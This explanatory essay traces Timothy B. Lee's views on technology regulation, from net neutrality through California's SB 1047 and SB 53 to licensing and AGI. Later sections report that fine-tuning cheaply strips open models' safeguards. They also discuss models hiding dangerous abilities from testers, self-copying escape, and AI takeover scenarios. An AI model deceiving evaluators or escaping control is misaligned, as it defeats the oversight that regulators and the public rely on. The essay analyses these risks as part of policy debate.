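# Timothy B. Lee on how AI should be regulated

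## Lee's background and his case against net neutrality rules

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who writes about technology, economics and public policy. Since 2023 he has published Understanding AI, a newsletter about how AI systems work, how they may affect the economy and how the law should treat them. He starts from a presumption against new rules, which shaped his writing on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the safety of large AI models. By then he had been writing about technology regulation for about twenty years. One of his most detailed early arguments was against net neutrality rules, and he later revised part of it.

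Lee has a master's degree in computer science from Princeton and reported for the Washington Post, Vox and the technology site Ars Technica before he started the newsletter. He works on it full-time, without outside investors or donors. His earlier work was closer to advocacy. From 2004 to 2009, according to the biography in *Articles by Tim Lee*, he contributed to the Technology Liberation Front, a blog whose stated purpose was to keep politicians' hands off the internet. In 2008 he was a doctoral student at Princeton and an adjunct scholar (an outside affiliate) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. On the newsletter's page, he calls himself a reporter and gives no political label.

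Four legal terms come up throughout his arguments. An ex ante rule is a requirement that a maker must meet before building or releasing a product. For example, a toy company must have a children's toy tested for lead before shops can stock it. Liability applies after someone is harmed, as when a grocer who left a spill on the floor has to pay the customer who slipped on it. Licensing requires people to get the government's permission before doing certain work, as barbers must in most American states. Preemption determines which government's rules apply. Federal law sets the nutrition panel on packaged food, for instance, so a state cannot require a different one.

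Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic without favouritism. A law requiring it doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Congress would write the rule before most of the feared harm had happened, but providers wouldn't need a permit or have to pass a test. Regulators would step in when a provider blocked or slowed traffic.

### The argument of "The Durable Internet"

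Cato published Lee's paper, *The Durable Internet*, on November 12, 2008, eight days after Barack Obama's election had raised the hopes of people who wanted a net neutrality law. Lee (2008) began with the "end-to-end" principle. Computers split data into small addressed parcels called packets, and under this principle the network only has to deliver them, regardless of their contents. He valued the principle because it kept networks cheap to build and let anyone launch a new service without asking a network owner first. For example, someone who writes a program for phone calls over the internet does not need the phone company's permission.

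So far he agreed with the activists. He also rejected the claim that providers had to depart from end-to-end delivery to stay in business, according to Techdirt's review, *The Paper On Network Neutrality That Any Policy Maker Needs To Read*. This annoyed some opponents of regulation. Richard Bennett objected in *Missing the point of the Internet* (2008) that networks' voluntary agreements to exchange traffic mattered more than end-to-end design, and that operators already discriminated among packets in useful ways.

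Lee disagreed with the activists about how easily the principle could be lost. In *How Fragile Is the Internet?*, a summary he wrote for the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, he complained that both camps imagined a lever in the network closet that AT&T, Verizon or Comcast could simply switch to "off". He thought network owners had much less control than that.

Part of his reasoning was technical. Activists feared deep packet inspection, which looks inside packets to identify what they carry. Lee replied that engineers had to describe each kind of traffic they wanted to block, so the filters would always lag behind new applications and sometimes block the wrong thing. He also argued that users could resist the controls. Kiesling, in *More Nuanced Net Neutrality Discussions*, quotes a report on the paper by the journalist Julian Sanchez that includes two of Lee's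 examples: the Defense Department had failed to stamp out uses of ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, that it thought frivolous, and Comcast would only have driven users to encryption sooner if it had kept throttling the file-sharing system BitTorrent.

He put more weight on the economics. AOL and CompuServe had tried to manage everything on their networks and bogged down while they were still a small fraction of the internet's later size. A provider that turned its service into a similar closed network would make it much less useful. Some customers would switch to a rival. Where there was no good rival, some would cancel and use the connection at work or in a library, and others would drop to a cheaper plan. Lee therefore thought the argument held even with limited competition. This matters because most American homes had only a phone company and a cable company to choose from.

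A reader of the CITP post pointed out that a provider could list what it allows and block everything else, rather than list what it blocks. Lee replied that few people would pay for access to such a small part of the web. Other readers pressed him on less obvious methods, such as a bookseller paying Comcast to make Amazon's site slightly unreliable. Lee doubted that Comcast could do this often enough to earn much money while keeping it secret.

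The debate already had one real case, Comcast's interference with BitTorrent traffic in 2007. Lee found plenty to criticise in it, but pointed out that it concerned a single protocol and that customers, the press and politicians had reacted fiercely. He thought this reaction would deter other providers. The case is weaker evidence than he suggested, because the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the federal telecoms regulator, also issued an order against Comcast. Since Comcast backed down while under pressure from the regulator, we can't infer much about what customers could have achieved alone.

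### What he expected a regulator to do

Lee based the other half of his case on history, mainly that of the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the first federal regulatory agency. Congress created it in 1887, after farmers and small merchants complained that railroads gave big shippers better prices. The law barred railroads from charging different prices for similar traffic in similar circumstances, or giving any customer an "undue or unreasonable preference". Lee compared this wording with the leading net neutrality bill of the previous Congress, which would have made providers deliver content on a "reasonable and nondiscriminatory" basis, in *A History Lesson For Those Advocating Network Neutrality Laws*, one of a series of Techdirt posts he drew from his research for the Cato paper.

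The commission disappointed its supporters. Its first chairman, Thomas Cooley, was an ally of the railroads, and its staff was overwhelmed by paperwork from dozens of companies about thousands of routes. For about two decades it mostly approved what the railroads did. In 1920 Congress, worried that overbuilt railroads would fail, let it restrict entry to the industry and set minimum rates. In 1935 it gained authority over trucking, which had been undercutting the railroads. From then until the late 1970s, a trucker needed a certificate, which was a form of license, to carry goods across state lines, and the commission refused new certificates when it thought there was already too much competition. Licensing at first protected the railroads. Later the established trucking firms gained influence at the commission and used the certificates to keep out newcomers.

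Lee also cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which limited competition among airlines until the 1970s, and the FCC, which protected AT&T's telephone monopoly until the company's break-up in 1984. He drew two lessons from the ICC's failure. The lawmakers who wrote the 1887 law had badly underestimated how complicated the railroad industry was and how hard it would be to oversee. The railroads had also gained control of the commission, which economists call "regulatory capture". He argued that capture is likely because a railroad company cares far more about railroad regulation than any passenger or farmer does, and works harder to get its friends appointed.

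In *Railroad Network Neutrality and New Technologies* (2006), a Technology Liberation Front post that accompanied an op-ed he wrote for the New York Times, Lee acknowledged that historians disagree about how early the railroads captured the commission. Gabriel Kolko held that the railroads privately welcomed regulation from the start. Their price-fixing pools kept collapsing because members gave customers secret rebates, and a law that banned rebates and required prices to be published would hold the pools together. Others, such as Hoogenboom, thought the commission was merely ineffectual in its first fifteen years. Lee worried most about a repeat of 1935. He expected wireless companies to challenge cable and telephone lines one day, and feared that the incumbents, already regulated themselves, would ask Congress to regulate the newcomers too in the name of fairness.

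Lee's argument depends more on that worry than on the similar wording. By his own account, the non-discrimination clause of 1887 had little effect, good or bad, and the serious damage came from powers over prices and entry that Congress added 33 and 48 years later. A net neutrality law would resemble the clause, so the history is evidence against it only if non-discrimination rules tend to lead to controls on prices and entry.

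### Schultze's objections and Lee's replies

Stephen Schultze, then at Harvard's Berkman Center, read a draft of Lee's paper in March 2008 and argued with him about it by email. He published his criticism, *Tim Lee's Twin Fallacies* (Managing Miracles, 2008), the day the paper came out. He first objected that Lee treated one narrow rule against discrimination as if it carried the faults of every regulatory agency since 1887. Schultze argued that Lee had to show that the non-discrimination language caused the commission's failures, and that the markets and agencies were alike enough for those failures to recur. He also offered a counterexample from the FCC. Its Carterfone decision made AT&T accept other companies' devices on its lines, and its Computer Inquiries set the terms on which AT&T could deal with the new computing services. Schultze wrote that most scholars credit such rules with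 letting dial-up internet providers flourish.

Lee (2008), in *The ICC and Network Neutrality*, argued that net neutrality rules could have unintended consequences, though he did not predict a repeat of the railroad commission's failures. He asked readers to imagine an ordinary member of Congress in 1887 who votes for reasonable and non-discriminatory railroad rates, then learns that the new commission will spend much of its life limiting competition. Nothing in the law's text hinted at this. A member voting on net neutrality in 2009 would be in the same position, Lee wrote. He said nobody could know what mistakes regulators would make, but history suggested that they would favour well-organised incumbents over consumers. One likely source of trouble was the lack of a clear definition of net neutrality, since even its advocates disagreed about whether a provider could give some kinds of traffic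 priority. A vague law leaves regulators with wide discretion and companies unsure what is legal. Lee concluded that regulation should be "a last resort" for clear problems that nothing else can solve, and that the threats activists warned about were "highly speculative".

Lee's reply fairly corrects Schultze's reading of him, but it also narrows his claim from a forecast of what a net neutrality law would do to an argument about who bears the burden of proof. Bennett, who opposed the law himself, called the case "weak and non-specific". His criticism is understandable, because a warning about unforeseeable consequences applies to any proposed statute. The reply also did not address Carterfone, a non-discrimination rule that had worked. An advocate at Public Knowledge, which supported net neutrality, had described the dispute as a choice between risking imperfect regulation and risking discrimination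 by providers. On that view, the choice depends a good deal on how likely discrimination was.

Schultze's second complaint was that he expected providers to leave ordinary service roughly where it was and sell better delivery to companies that paid, rather than block websites. Customers would notice no change, and some new application would fail without their ever hearing of it. Lee replied on the Technology Liberation Front (2008) that this was much milder than what activists usually described, and that if existing services kept working, there would be "plenty of time" to decide what to do afterwards. He also doubted that it was happening, because a provider with such a plan would hold ordinary speeds down. Verizon was instead spending billions of dollars on FiOS, its new fibre network, and Comcast was upgrading its cables in response.

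In a second post two days after his first, on Managing Miracles (2008), Schultze wrote that providers build faster networks because they can charge more for them, and that an upgrade is a convenient moment to leave non-payers in the slow lane. He then asked what acting after discrimination occurred would involve. The FCC can write detailed rules in advance, or it can set broad principles and enforce them case by case. Lee opposed both detailed rules and giving the FCC clearer principles to enforce, which to Schultze amounted to "no regulation at all". Lee's comments under the Techdirt post support that reading. He called the FCC's action against Comcast a "power grab" and said the courts would probably rein it in, but that order was the only current example of dealing with discrimination after the fact. Lee could still say that Congress might legislate later if things got worse, but he could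 not point to a working remedy in the meantime.

They also disagreed about the backbone, the long-distance networks that join local providers together. The largest backbone companies carried one another's traffic for free, which is called settlement-free peering, and Lee thought this would stop local providers from using their control over household connections to gain power over the rest of the internet. Schultze thought the arrangement was already starting to break down and cited recent disputes in which backbone companies had cut each other off. Lee answered that if a company like Verizon had the leverage to charge the backbone for access to its customers, it would already be doing so.

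### What he changed his mind about

By 2012 events had gone against him on both speeds and the backbone, and he said so. Lee (2012), in *Four signs America's broadband policy is failing*, an article for Ars Technica, explained why he had become more worried about the broadband market since the Cato paper:

- In 2010 Verizon announced that it would stop extending FiOS, leaving out Baltimore, downtown Boston and Lee's own apartment in Philadelphia. He had expected an arms race between phone and cable companies and now saw "a truce".
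- The same year Comcast made Level 3, a backbone company that it had until then been paying, pay it instead. Level 3 had just won a contract to deliver Netflix's video. Lee had built a whole paper on the assumption that money flowed the other way, and compared himself to a geologist who sees water running uphill.
- A Berkman Center report of 2009 found American broadband mediocre. Its critics argued over whether the country ranked fifteenth in the world or nearer eighth, when a hands-off policy that really spurred investment should have put it well ahead.
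- No third competitor had appeared in most places to challenge the phone and cable companies.

Lee remained sceptical of net neutrality rules, but he now wanted action to limit the size of the companies. *Keeping the Internet Competitive* (Lee, 2012) proposed that large providers publish the terms on which they connect to other networks, and that Congress forbid mergers that would give one firm more than perhaps 10 or 15 percent of the high-speed market. Comcast already had over 20 percent, but Lee considered breaking it up a last resort, partly because that would punish a company for investing well. He still distrusted regulators. If one provider grew strong enough to charge everybody else for access, he argued, the FCC would have to referee endless disputes, as it had with AT&T, and would do it badly. He thought a simple limit on size would avoid the need for complicated regulation later.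 In 2008 he had said there would be time to act after the harm appeared, but in 2012 he warned that waiting would leave only unpleasant options.

He had also come to accept Schultze's counterexample. In the same essay, he credits Carterfone with creating the market for modems, through which most households reached the internet in the 1990s, and describes the FCC's early rules for AT&T as a way to limit the harm from privileges that government had granted. Phone and cable companies depend on public streets and, in many states, on the power to take easements over private land. That gave Lee a reason to treat them differently from shoe factories or restaurants, which he was content to leave to ordinary competition.

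By May 2014, when he was at Vox, Lee had moved further toward accepting regulation. Glass and Lee (2014) is an online debate in *Rational Actors* about the FCC's "fast lane" proposal. Its programme note lists among the topics his "personal evolution" on the need for at least some regulation to preserve the open internet. According to the note, he also argued that a merger of Comcast and Time Warner would make the existing problems worse. The note does not specify which regulation he had come to accept, and it may have been the kind of merger control he had proposed two years before.

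## California's SB 1047 and liability for open-weight models

Ten years after that debate, Lee wrote about SB 1047, a California bill to make developers of the largest AI models test them and guard against catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had introduced the bill, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024. Lee spent a week in July talking to supporters and critics, then published his most detailed article on an AI bill, *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, in Understanding AI. He found that some critics were attacking provisions Wiener had already dropped, but he agreed with them that the bill could discourage companies from releasing large open-weight models.

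An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are public, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Lee valued such models because startups and academics often can't afford to train their own, and some people want to run a model on their own devices. Meta's Llama was the leading example. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company had saved billions of dollars by publishing its data-centre designs and letting suppliers standardise on them, and he expected open models to benefit the company too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said open weights would help small companies compete, speaking at the same San Francisco event where Wiener defended his bill.

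### What the bill required in July 2024

The bill applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) and the computing cost more than $100 million. Meta had just released Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model up to then. Training it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, less than two-fifths of the threshold. The bill would not have covered that model, but Lee was thinking about its successor.

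A developer above both thresholds would have had to protect the model from theft during training and be able to shut down every copy it controlled. It would also have needed a written safety policy giving "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity.

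The bill therefore combined an ex ante rule with liability. If a developer broke the rules, California's attorney general could sue for a fine of up to 10 percent of the training cost, plus punitive damages, which had no such limit. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the fine would be at most $10 million, which Meta could easily pay.

### Lee's argument about fine-tuned copies

Lee objected mainly to how the bill treated fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how an existing model behaves. The bill extended a developer's duties to derivatives, the versions other people made by fine-tuning its model. Meta trains Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but researchers had shown that fine-tuning easily removes such safeguards, and Meta can't prevent this once the weights are public. The bill could have required Meta to vouch for the altered versions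 too, and keeping the weights private might have been the only sure way to comply.

Lee thought SB 1047 was ambiguous, and that if one reading could bring millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer would tell the client to play it safe. He did not predict that Meta would lose in court.

Lee compared the problem to truck bombs. Anyone can fill a truck with fertiliser and diesel fuel, and a manufacturer forced to certify that nobody would do so might have to stop selling trucks. The comparison overstates the duty, since SB 1047 would have required reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that, under the bill, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Trucks are also interchangeable to a bomber, whereas a new frontier model might give an attacker an ability that no other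 downloadable model has, and the attacker can copy it for free. Lee's analogy fits best where criminals already have other tools that work about as well.

Lee also argued that models useful for cyberattacks are useful for finding and fixing weaknesses in software. The defensive uses might "vastly outweigh" the offensive ones, he wrote, but he could not tell whether a court would let Meta count them in its favour. The danger from offensive uses has become more concrete since then. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was increasing the speed and scale of attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interpreted their warning to mean that nobody can now restrict powerful offensive capabilities to well-meaning users. Mythos is an Anthropic model with strong hacking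 skills, which the company first gave to selected firms so that they could strengthen their defences. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that releasing its weights in February 2026 would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That figure is a guess about an event that didn't happen, but it illustrates a gap in Lee's argument, which doesn't account for timing. Defenders may gain more in the long run, but they need time to repair their systems, and an open release gives attackers the model on the same day as defenders.

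### The $100 million threshold

Lee also thought the bill could end up doing almost nothing. The version the Senate passed covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024, and it let officials change the computing threshold. Wiener removed the performance test and added the $100 million condition, which regulators could not alter. This made little difference in 2024, because 10^26 FLOP cost roughly $100 million. Lee expected the two thresholds to diverge as computing got cheaper and companies learned to train models more efficiently, so powerful models could eventually cost less than $100 million to train and fall outside the bill.

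A rough calculation, for illustration only, shows how quickly that could happen:

- At the 2024 price, one dollar buys about 10^18 FLOP. If the price halves every two years, $100 million buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2028.
- Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* says the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. That is three doublings in four years, so each operation in 2028 does the work of eight in 2024.
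- A developer spending just under $100 million in 2028 could then match a model that would have taken 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP, and about $3.2 billion, in 2024. The law would not apply to it.

Supporters of open weights would welcome this, but Lee thought that people who feared powerful AI should count it as a failure, because a model's danger depends on what it can do rather than on what it cost. He thought training costs might never need to exceed $100 million, which would leave the law "toothless", or might climb so high that not even Zuckerberg could afford to give a model away. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose projections many AI pessimists shared, expected companies to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on training clusters by 2030. Lee saw a good chance that costs would end up somewhere in between, where the law would matter most. In that case, he expected it to produce a market with strong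 proprietary models and much weaker open ones.

### Mowshowitz's reply

Lee accepted that strict rules would make sense if large models posed an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent loss of human control over the future. Dan Hendrycks, who headed the bill's most important co-sponsoring group, put the chance that AI would pose such a risk at 80 percent. Lee was unconvinced by the case for existential risk, so the bill looked to him like "overkill".

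Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, told Lee that if SB 1047 stopped releases, this was "a sign that they should have been stopped". Lee thought this reasoning was sound for extinction risk but much more dubious for "garden-variety risks". A $500 million attack on a power grid falls between the two. They disagreed about how well the law would separate good releases from bad ones. Mowshowitz assumed that a company unable to give reasonable assurance had a dangerous model. Lee expected companies to hold back useful models as well, because they couldn't predict what a court would decide.

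### What the August amendments changed

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024, partly at Anthropic's request. Calvin listed the changes on behalf of the co-sponsor in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. "Reasonable care", the usual standard in lawsuits over accidents, replaced "reasonable assurance". The state could seek civil penalties from developers only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer would be responsible for a harm only if its model had "materially enabled" it. Anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model would have no obligations under the bill.

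The last of these protected the people doing the fine-tuning, so it did not address Lee's concern. According to Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer stayed responsible unless the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. That is far below the threshold, so Meta was still responsible in the case that worried Lee.

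The new standard of care did more to meet his objection. As Mowshowitz explained, reasonable care depends on weighing the burden of a precaution against its benefits, so Meta would have had some room to argue about trade-offs, though it is hard to say how much. Under the bill, courts were to consider the quality of a developer's safety plan, whether the developer had followed it, how rigorously it had investigated the risks, and how its plan compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. The list, which was not exhaustive, did not mention a model's benefits. The comparison with rivals could also have counted against Meta, since a company that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse and cut off a customer.

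The phrase "materially enabled" dealt with much of the truck problem. Calvin wrote that if an attacker could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, the original developer would not be liable. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. That left the risk that a new model would give attackers real additional help, and the bill's supporters wanted developers to hesitate in that situation.

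Supporters also said the bill changed less than its critics feared. Brookings argued that AI developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, and that the bill mostly spelled out that duty for frontier models. It conceded that open releases would become harder if a jury found it unreasonable to release a dangerous model without restrictions, but said this mattered only to the extent that existing law didn't already have the same effect. This argument is stronger on what the law would require than on how Meta would respond. Meta had released Llama 3.1 under existing tort law, but the bill would have given the attorney general clear authority to sue and required a published safety plan that could be used as evidence. Mowshowitz listed both among the bill's main effects.

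Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, reports that opinion on the bill had split by September. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, as did the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who feared that its shutdown requirement would deter people from building on open models. The final text limited that requirement to copies under the developer's control. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, supported the bill. Bengio argued that open models carry a real risk of irreversible harm. Anthropic gave the bill measured support and warned of serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

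### The veto and Lee's alternative

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He wrote that the bill could give the public false confidence because it covered only the most expensive models, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. CSET's *Governor Newsom Vetoes Sweeping AI Regulation SB 1047* reports that observers also attributed the veto to lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and to opposition from prominent California members of Congress. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures*, Wiener replied that nobody can enforce the industry's voluntary commitments.

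The next day Lee wrote, in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), that the bill had come "pretty close" to banning large open-weight models. That claim was too strong for the amended text. Lee based it on the same guess about Meta's lawyers and did not discuss how the August changes had reduced Meta's exposure. He also thought Wiener might have succeeded with a bill limited to proprietary models, since the big labs already took many of the precautions it required.

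Lee proposed regulating AI systems rather than models. He imagined a legislator in 1984 who worries about bombs with electronic triggers and cameras hidden in locker rooms, and so makes Intel and Motorola certify the safety of every chip. The same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera, so testing the sensor reveals little. Lee preferred questions about particular uses, such as how to approve AI-powered medical apps, whether hiring software discriminates, or whether anyone may sell an app that makes fake nude images of real people. He did not present this as a way to regulate less, and he shared some of the libertarian-minded critic Dean Ball's concern that rules for systems could be more burdensome.

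Lee's examples all involve a company with a product to inspect. A criminal who downloads a model and uses it to attack a hospital sells nothing, and the police can act only once they know about the crime. Readers raised this problem in the comments, and one asked what rules on applications could do if North Korea fine-tuned a Llama model and ran millions of copies to hack infrastructure. Replying to another reader on Understanding AI, Lee said that if he thought AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons he would "probably favor something much stronger than SB 1047". That reply covers only the extreme case, not large-scale misuse that falls well short of nuclear war.

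### SB 53 and the open-weight market since the veto

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a second bill by Wiener, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own plan, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Wiener's office said in a press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems.

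SB 53 omits the provision Lee objected to most, since it does not make developers liable for what strangers do with fine-tuned copies of their models. Lee does not appear to have published an opinion on SB 53, and he may not approve of it, because it still regulates models rather than systems.

The new law also drops the $100 million test. It applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Cheaper computing will bring more models under the law instead of exempting them, though Reason Foundation notes that a fixed threshold still misses models that reach the same ability with less computing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes 10^26 FLOP as several orders of magnitude beyond current training runs, which can't be right because Meta had come within a factor of three by July 2024.

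Because of the veto, nobody can test Lee's prediction about SB 1047's effect on the market. His forecast on training costs is also hard to check, since leading developers seldom publish theirs. The record on open-weight releases is clearer. *The best Chinese open-weight models*, by Lee's colleague Williams (2025), recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model. A Stanford analysis covered in The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* found that Alibaba's Qwen models had overtaken Llama in downloads, and that 63 percent of new fine-tuned models were built on Chinese ones. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) treats that release as the start of a new fight over who may build and distribute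 AI.

Open-weight models did not become "much weaker" than proprietary ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the gap at about six months in 2026 and said it had been steady for years. Price has become a bigger attraction. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) that cheaper models can handle many routine tasks for as little as a fiftieth of the cost.

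Lee had treated Meta's decision as decisive for the market, which was reasonable in 2024. The Chinese releases weaken the case for SB 1047, because California would have struggled to collect a fine from a company in Beijing, and attackers could have used the company's models anyway. They also weaken Lee's warning about the bill, since startups would still have had strong open models to build on, though not American ones.

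Having no rules is risky for open models too. A July 2026 article in Lawfare warned that if governments have no agreed way to assess a dangerous open release, national security agencies will easily persuade political leaders to clamp down. Lee made a similar argument about broadband in 2012, saying that waiting too long would leave regulators with only bad options.

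## Whether governments should act on AGI before it arrives

Lee has been more willing to let governments wait on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people at most mental work, than he was on broadband in 2012. His main article on the subject, Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* (2025), followed a podcast interview that year between Ezra Klein, Lee's former boss at Vox, and Ben Buchanan, a senior adviser on AI policy in the Biden White House. Buchanan expected transformative AI before the end of the decade and wanted journalists and policymakers to take that possibility more seriously. In the article, Lee asked what taking it seriously would mean.

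A professor who writes the newsletter Computing and Society described the rest of Lee's argument in a reply, *How should AI be regulated?* Lee began with a column by Kevin Roose of the New York Times, who complained that no level of government had a realistic plan for AI's risks or benefits. In the professor's summary, most of what Roose recommended was common sense and had little to do with AGI. Lee then asked, "What if the best AI policy is no AI policy?" He argued that regulation costs money and tends to slow a technology down, so a government that doesn't know what it is regulating may do best to leave it alone for now. The professor took him to mean that rules should wait until companies are close to having products.

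Lee also questioned a point often made by people who want early action, that Congress waited too long to regulate social media. In Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* (2023), he noted a fairly broad consensus that social media had deepened partisan divisions and harmed mental health, especially among teenage girls. But he doubted that Congress could have anticipated this 10 or 20 years earlier, and people still disagreed about the remedy. This is a good argument against restricting a technology based on guesses, but a weaker one against rules that help a government learn. For example, a law requiring social media companies to share data with researchers could have been useful even if nobody in Congress had predicted the harm.

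Lee seems to hold a presumption against AI regulation that a good argument could overcome, although his question can sound like opposition to every AI rule. A commenter under the professor's post, apparently Lee although this is unconfirmed, called no regulation a "default assumption until someone comes up with a compelling argument". The commenter had found most proposals unconvincing but did not rule out regulation in every area of AI. Lee's signed work is consistent with this. During the fight over SB 1047, he was open to rules on medical apps and hiring software, and in 2023 he proposed a new federal agency.

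Someone with a presumption against rules, unlike someone who opposes them all, has to consider the evidence for a particular rule. The effect of the presumption then depends largely on what evidence counts as compelling. If only harm that has already happened counts, governments have to wait for an accident before acting, but if a well-supported forecast is enough, people have to argue about the forecasts.

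### Altman's proposal to license developers

The 2023 article responded to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had just asked senators for a new agency to license AI development "above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw a company's licence if it broke the agency's safety standards. Altman wanted those standards to cover dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself and escaping onto the internet. His written testimony, quoted in Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’*, was less definite and asked for "licensing or registration requirements". Licensing would give the government much more power than registration, because it could block a model rather than only know that it exists.

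Lee thought the plan would greatly expand federal power over AI, and he found little work on how it would operate. He preferred to start with what a regulator would test. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and entrepreneur who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives new medicines. Lee expected Republicans and Democrats to fight over which chatbot answers were harmful enough to keep a product off the market. Under the First Amendment, courts would probably strike down a requirement for a licence to generate political speech with AI.

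Testing for more extreme dangers had a different problem: people who fear superintelligent AI expect it to be good at deception, so it could pass the test by appearing weaker and more benign than it was. A model that was harmless alone could also become dangerous once someone built it into an agent, a system that makes plans and carries them out. Lee's point about deception is a serious objection to relying on a single test. The possibility of deception also makes waiting riskier, because a model that could fool a regulator could hide the danger from its developer and the public.

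He also worried that licensing would protect Google and OpenAI from startups, much as certificates had once protected established trucking firms. He suggested waiting "a year or two" before passing a major bill. Meanwhile, Congress could pay for research into AI's potential harms and create a cybersecurity agency modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and train derailments. The agency would check whether the operators of power plants, pipelines, military drones and self-driving cars were protecting them against hackers.

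Lee finds proposals persuasive when they would be worth adopting even if AGI never arrived, such as better cybersecurity. Hackers already attack pipelines, and better defences against them would also provide some protection if AGI did arrive. A licence to guard against a runaway model is worthwhile only if the forecast behind it is reasonably likely to be right.

### Lee's reasons for doubting an AI takeover

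Lee's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* (Understanding AI, 2025) reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for the most pessimistic forecast, that a superintelligent AI would take over the world and kill everyone. Lee didn't find their case very convincing, but he expected progress over the next decade to be fast enough that people should start taking such questions seriously. He also accepted their argument that developers won't be able to design AI models that predictably follow human instructions or values.

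Lee doubted that intelligence would give an AI enough power to defeat humanity. He argued that living things, wars and elections are too complex to predict from first principles, so even a brilliant AI would need real-world experiments, which are slow and often fail. Governments and large companies would also start with far more resources. The physicists of the Manhattan Project were cleverer than the politicians they worked for, but Roosevelt and Truman stayed in charge. Lee also expected the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people and rival labs to catch up within months, so people could defend themselves with other AI systems or retrained copies of the same one.

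The review's arguments make waiting to act look less dangerous, though it proposes no policy. If an AI has to run slow experiments and overcome well-resourced opponents to gain power, governments may have time to notice and respond. The argument about rivals also counts against any licensing system that leaves only one or two developers.

Lee's last reason is hard to reconcile with his concession about alignment. If developers can't make AI systems follow instructions reliably, people can't be sure that the defending systems will obey either. Lee could answer that only some of them need to obey, and today's models change their behaviour when developers retrain them. But copies of one model may share its faults. The review is also about extinction, so someone could accept all of it and still want early rules against AI-assisted attacks on hospitals or power grids.

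### Standards, and the case for acting early

The Computing and Society professor agreed with Lee that governments should regulate applications rather than AI in general, but thought they should have a policy before the products exist. A policy need not restrict anyone. Governments can bring competitors together to agree on common standards, as railroad companies once had to agree on the width of their tracks, although each had reasons to prefer its own. The professor suggested doing the same for watermarks, hidden signals in a chatbot's output that would help teachers detect essays written with AI, because no company will add them unless its rivals do.

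This avoids many of the drawbacks that Lee attributes to regulation. It works best when everyone gains from a common standard, as railroads do when they can buy the same engines. A lab that could get ahead by skipping an expensive safety test has less reason to agree to a standard or follow it, so the government might still need to enforce the standard.

The case for acting early on the worst risks is that nobody can reverse human extinction or recall a dangerous open-weight model after attackers have copied it. Lee's comparison to social media doesn't help much here, because Congress can still pass a law on social media after seeing the damage. Governments also need years to hire experts and develop tests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Claude developer Anthropic, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, Tolkien's walking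 tree, who takes a whole day to say hello.

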